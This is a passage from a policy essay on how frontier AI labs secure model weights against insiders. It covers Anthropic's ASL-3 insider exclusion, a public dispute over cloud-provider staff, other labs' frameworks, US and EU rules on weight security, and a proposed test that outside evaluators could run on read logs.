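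### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed which attackers the standard covers, in what it called a minor revision. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May, excludes all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state.

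The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it covers anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights, however skilled they are. Everyone else is a "basic" insider. At the example lab, a billing engineer who neither has nor can request such access would be a basic insider even if he were a skilled hacker. Moreno would be a sophisticated insider because her job involves testing models.

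So the standard covers employees who would have to break in, but not those who already have permission and could misuse it. Anthropic's two-party control applies mainly to employees with permission, and the logs record them too.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier labs as broadly equivalent to RAND's SL3, which RAND defines as a level that can probably stop insiders. Because of the exclusion, ASL-3 as Anthropic describes it falls short of SL3 on insiders, despite the similar name.

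Anthropic explained in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". That's candid, and probably better than promising protection the company can't deliver. But it leaves the largest gap in the standard where read logs would be most useful.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

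The most detailed public criticism concerns people who don't work for Anthropic at all. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues as follows:

1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Anthropic's weights are in many ordinary data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff could get physical access to the machines.
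4. With physical access, a competent team could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic therefore isn't keeping its promise.

The third step depends partly on logs. Habryka thinks it unlikely that Anthropic has cameras in these data centres or tamper-proof records of who touched which machine. Like an administrator who controls her own log, a provider's staff could alter the records of their own access. They could also quietly send a copy of the weights to a different machine when setting up a new server.

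Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in all its cloud environments, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that this kind of theft had been out of scope since the May 2025 change, because he counts people at partner companies as insiders. He added that at current capability levels his main worry was individual terrorists or small terrorist groups, and that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

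They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, whereas most readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies have authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which covers many more people than authorised access to the weights.

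Habryka has the better argument about the wording, because the policy's footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", which most people wouldn't take to include Amazon's staff. Karnofsky's reading is normal in the security field, where "insider" often includes partners, and he said he would push for clearer wording. The February 2026 report repeats the definition without settling the question.

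The theft seems unlikely. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year, and compared the potential scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But the dispute shows that a company's own read log can't cover everyone who could access its weights. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to keep audit logs and have protections against insiders. It doesn't say whether it can inspect those logs.

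### What other companies say

Anthropic's competitors have published less about access to weights than Anthropic has, and most of it is about goals rather than methods. The documents below date from 2025, and companies revise them often.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for a model that could significantly help with biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. This is clearer than most companies' goals because readers can look up what each level involves, including logging. But RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the framework would allow fairly weak protection against employees for a model that could significantly help with biological weapons.

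Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is unusual in setting a goal that includes insiders. For high-risk models, Microsoft aims to protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, and to limit access to the weights mostly to core research, safety and security teams. For the next level up, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations with "enhanced logging", but the framework doesn't define what those logs would contain.

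OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists controls for highly capable models, including continuous monitoring of security logs with staff on call day and night. OpenAI's rule that several people must approve access to research weights sounds similar to Anthropic's two-party control.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* would let only a small number of experts access its riskiest models, and would protect those models against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition leaves Meta a lot of room to decide which protections are worth paying for. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* aims to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The complaint in xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li describes a routine review that found something, and so reveals more about xAI's logs than the framework does.

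These companies shouldn't be ranked by how ambitious their goals sound. Anthropic looks worse than Microsoft on insiders only because it said which insiders it excludes. A company that promises to guard against "insider threats" without defining them may have the same gap.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees. A developer could describe read logs to meet this requirement, but the law doesn't mention them or set a minimum standard. However, a developer that breaks a specific promise in its published framework can be fined up to $1 million.

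Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If an employee sold the March model to a competitor, the example lab probably wouldn't have to report it under this provision. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a proposal for a national law, recommends a broader definition that includes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

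New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to log who reads the weights.

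Reporting duties like these give developers some incentive not to log who reads their weights. The deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that doesn't log reads will discover fewer thefts and have less to report. A law could fix this by requiring developers to log reads as well as report incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

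The code comes closest to asking for read logs. Each company has to define which attackers its security is meant to stop, including "insider threats". The code's measures for unreleased weights include:

- a register of every device and location that stores them
- alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage
- a check, at least every six months, of which people and programs have access
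- background checks on staff who have or might get "read or write access"

The register shows where the weights are but not who read them. The alerts cover copies to the wrong place, so they would miss a suspicious read on an approved machine. Those alerts would be hard to produce without logging access, so the code probably encourages read logs without requiring them. The background checks apply to the same kind of employees that Anthropic excludes from ASL-3, so Anthropic presumably has to address them some other way.

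Recent US federal rules don't require AI companies to log who reads their model weights. The May 2026 White House memorandum on logging applies to government agencies, and NIST's guidance on computing clusters is voluntary for private companies.

### What outsiders can check

Certificates are the easiest evidence to get, and Anthropic has several. They include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, in which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Both can include logging, but the company largely decides which systems and controls the audit covers, and neither standard was written for model weights. A lab with excellent logs for its customer database could pass even if it kept no logs for its research cluster.

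Audits specifically of weight security would be more useful. Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions", which it hasn't published. An audit of the design can't show whether the finished controls work, so the company also hires outside experts to attack its systems.

Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and has to approve the reviewer. A reviewer could ask for the evidence behind a statement such as "nobody took model weights", but Anthropic doesn't promise access to logs in its summary of the change.

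The August 2026 risk report contains a statement of that kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Anthropic reports that nobody took weights. This is very plausible, since the key let people use the models without giving them the files, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

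In October 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Anthropic doesn't mention security logs when describing this access. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on what access such evaluators need, which would be a good place to include security logs.

An evaluator could test a read log without seeing anything sensitive. Suppose she makes 30 reads of harmless test files, at times and from machines that the example lab's security team doesn't know in advance. A week later, she asks the lab for the 30 records. If the logging system misses 10% of reads at random, the chance that it recorded all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the lab also gives her a root hash of the log every hour, it can't add missing records later without her noticing.

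The test would cover only the storage she knew about, so the lab would also have to show her its list of where the weights are. She wouldn't need to see any researcher's name or learn which checkpoints the lab considers its best.
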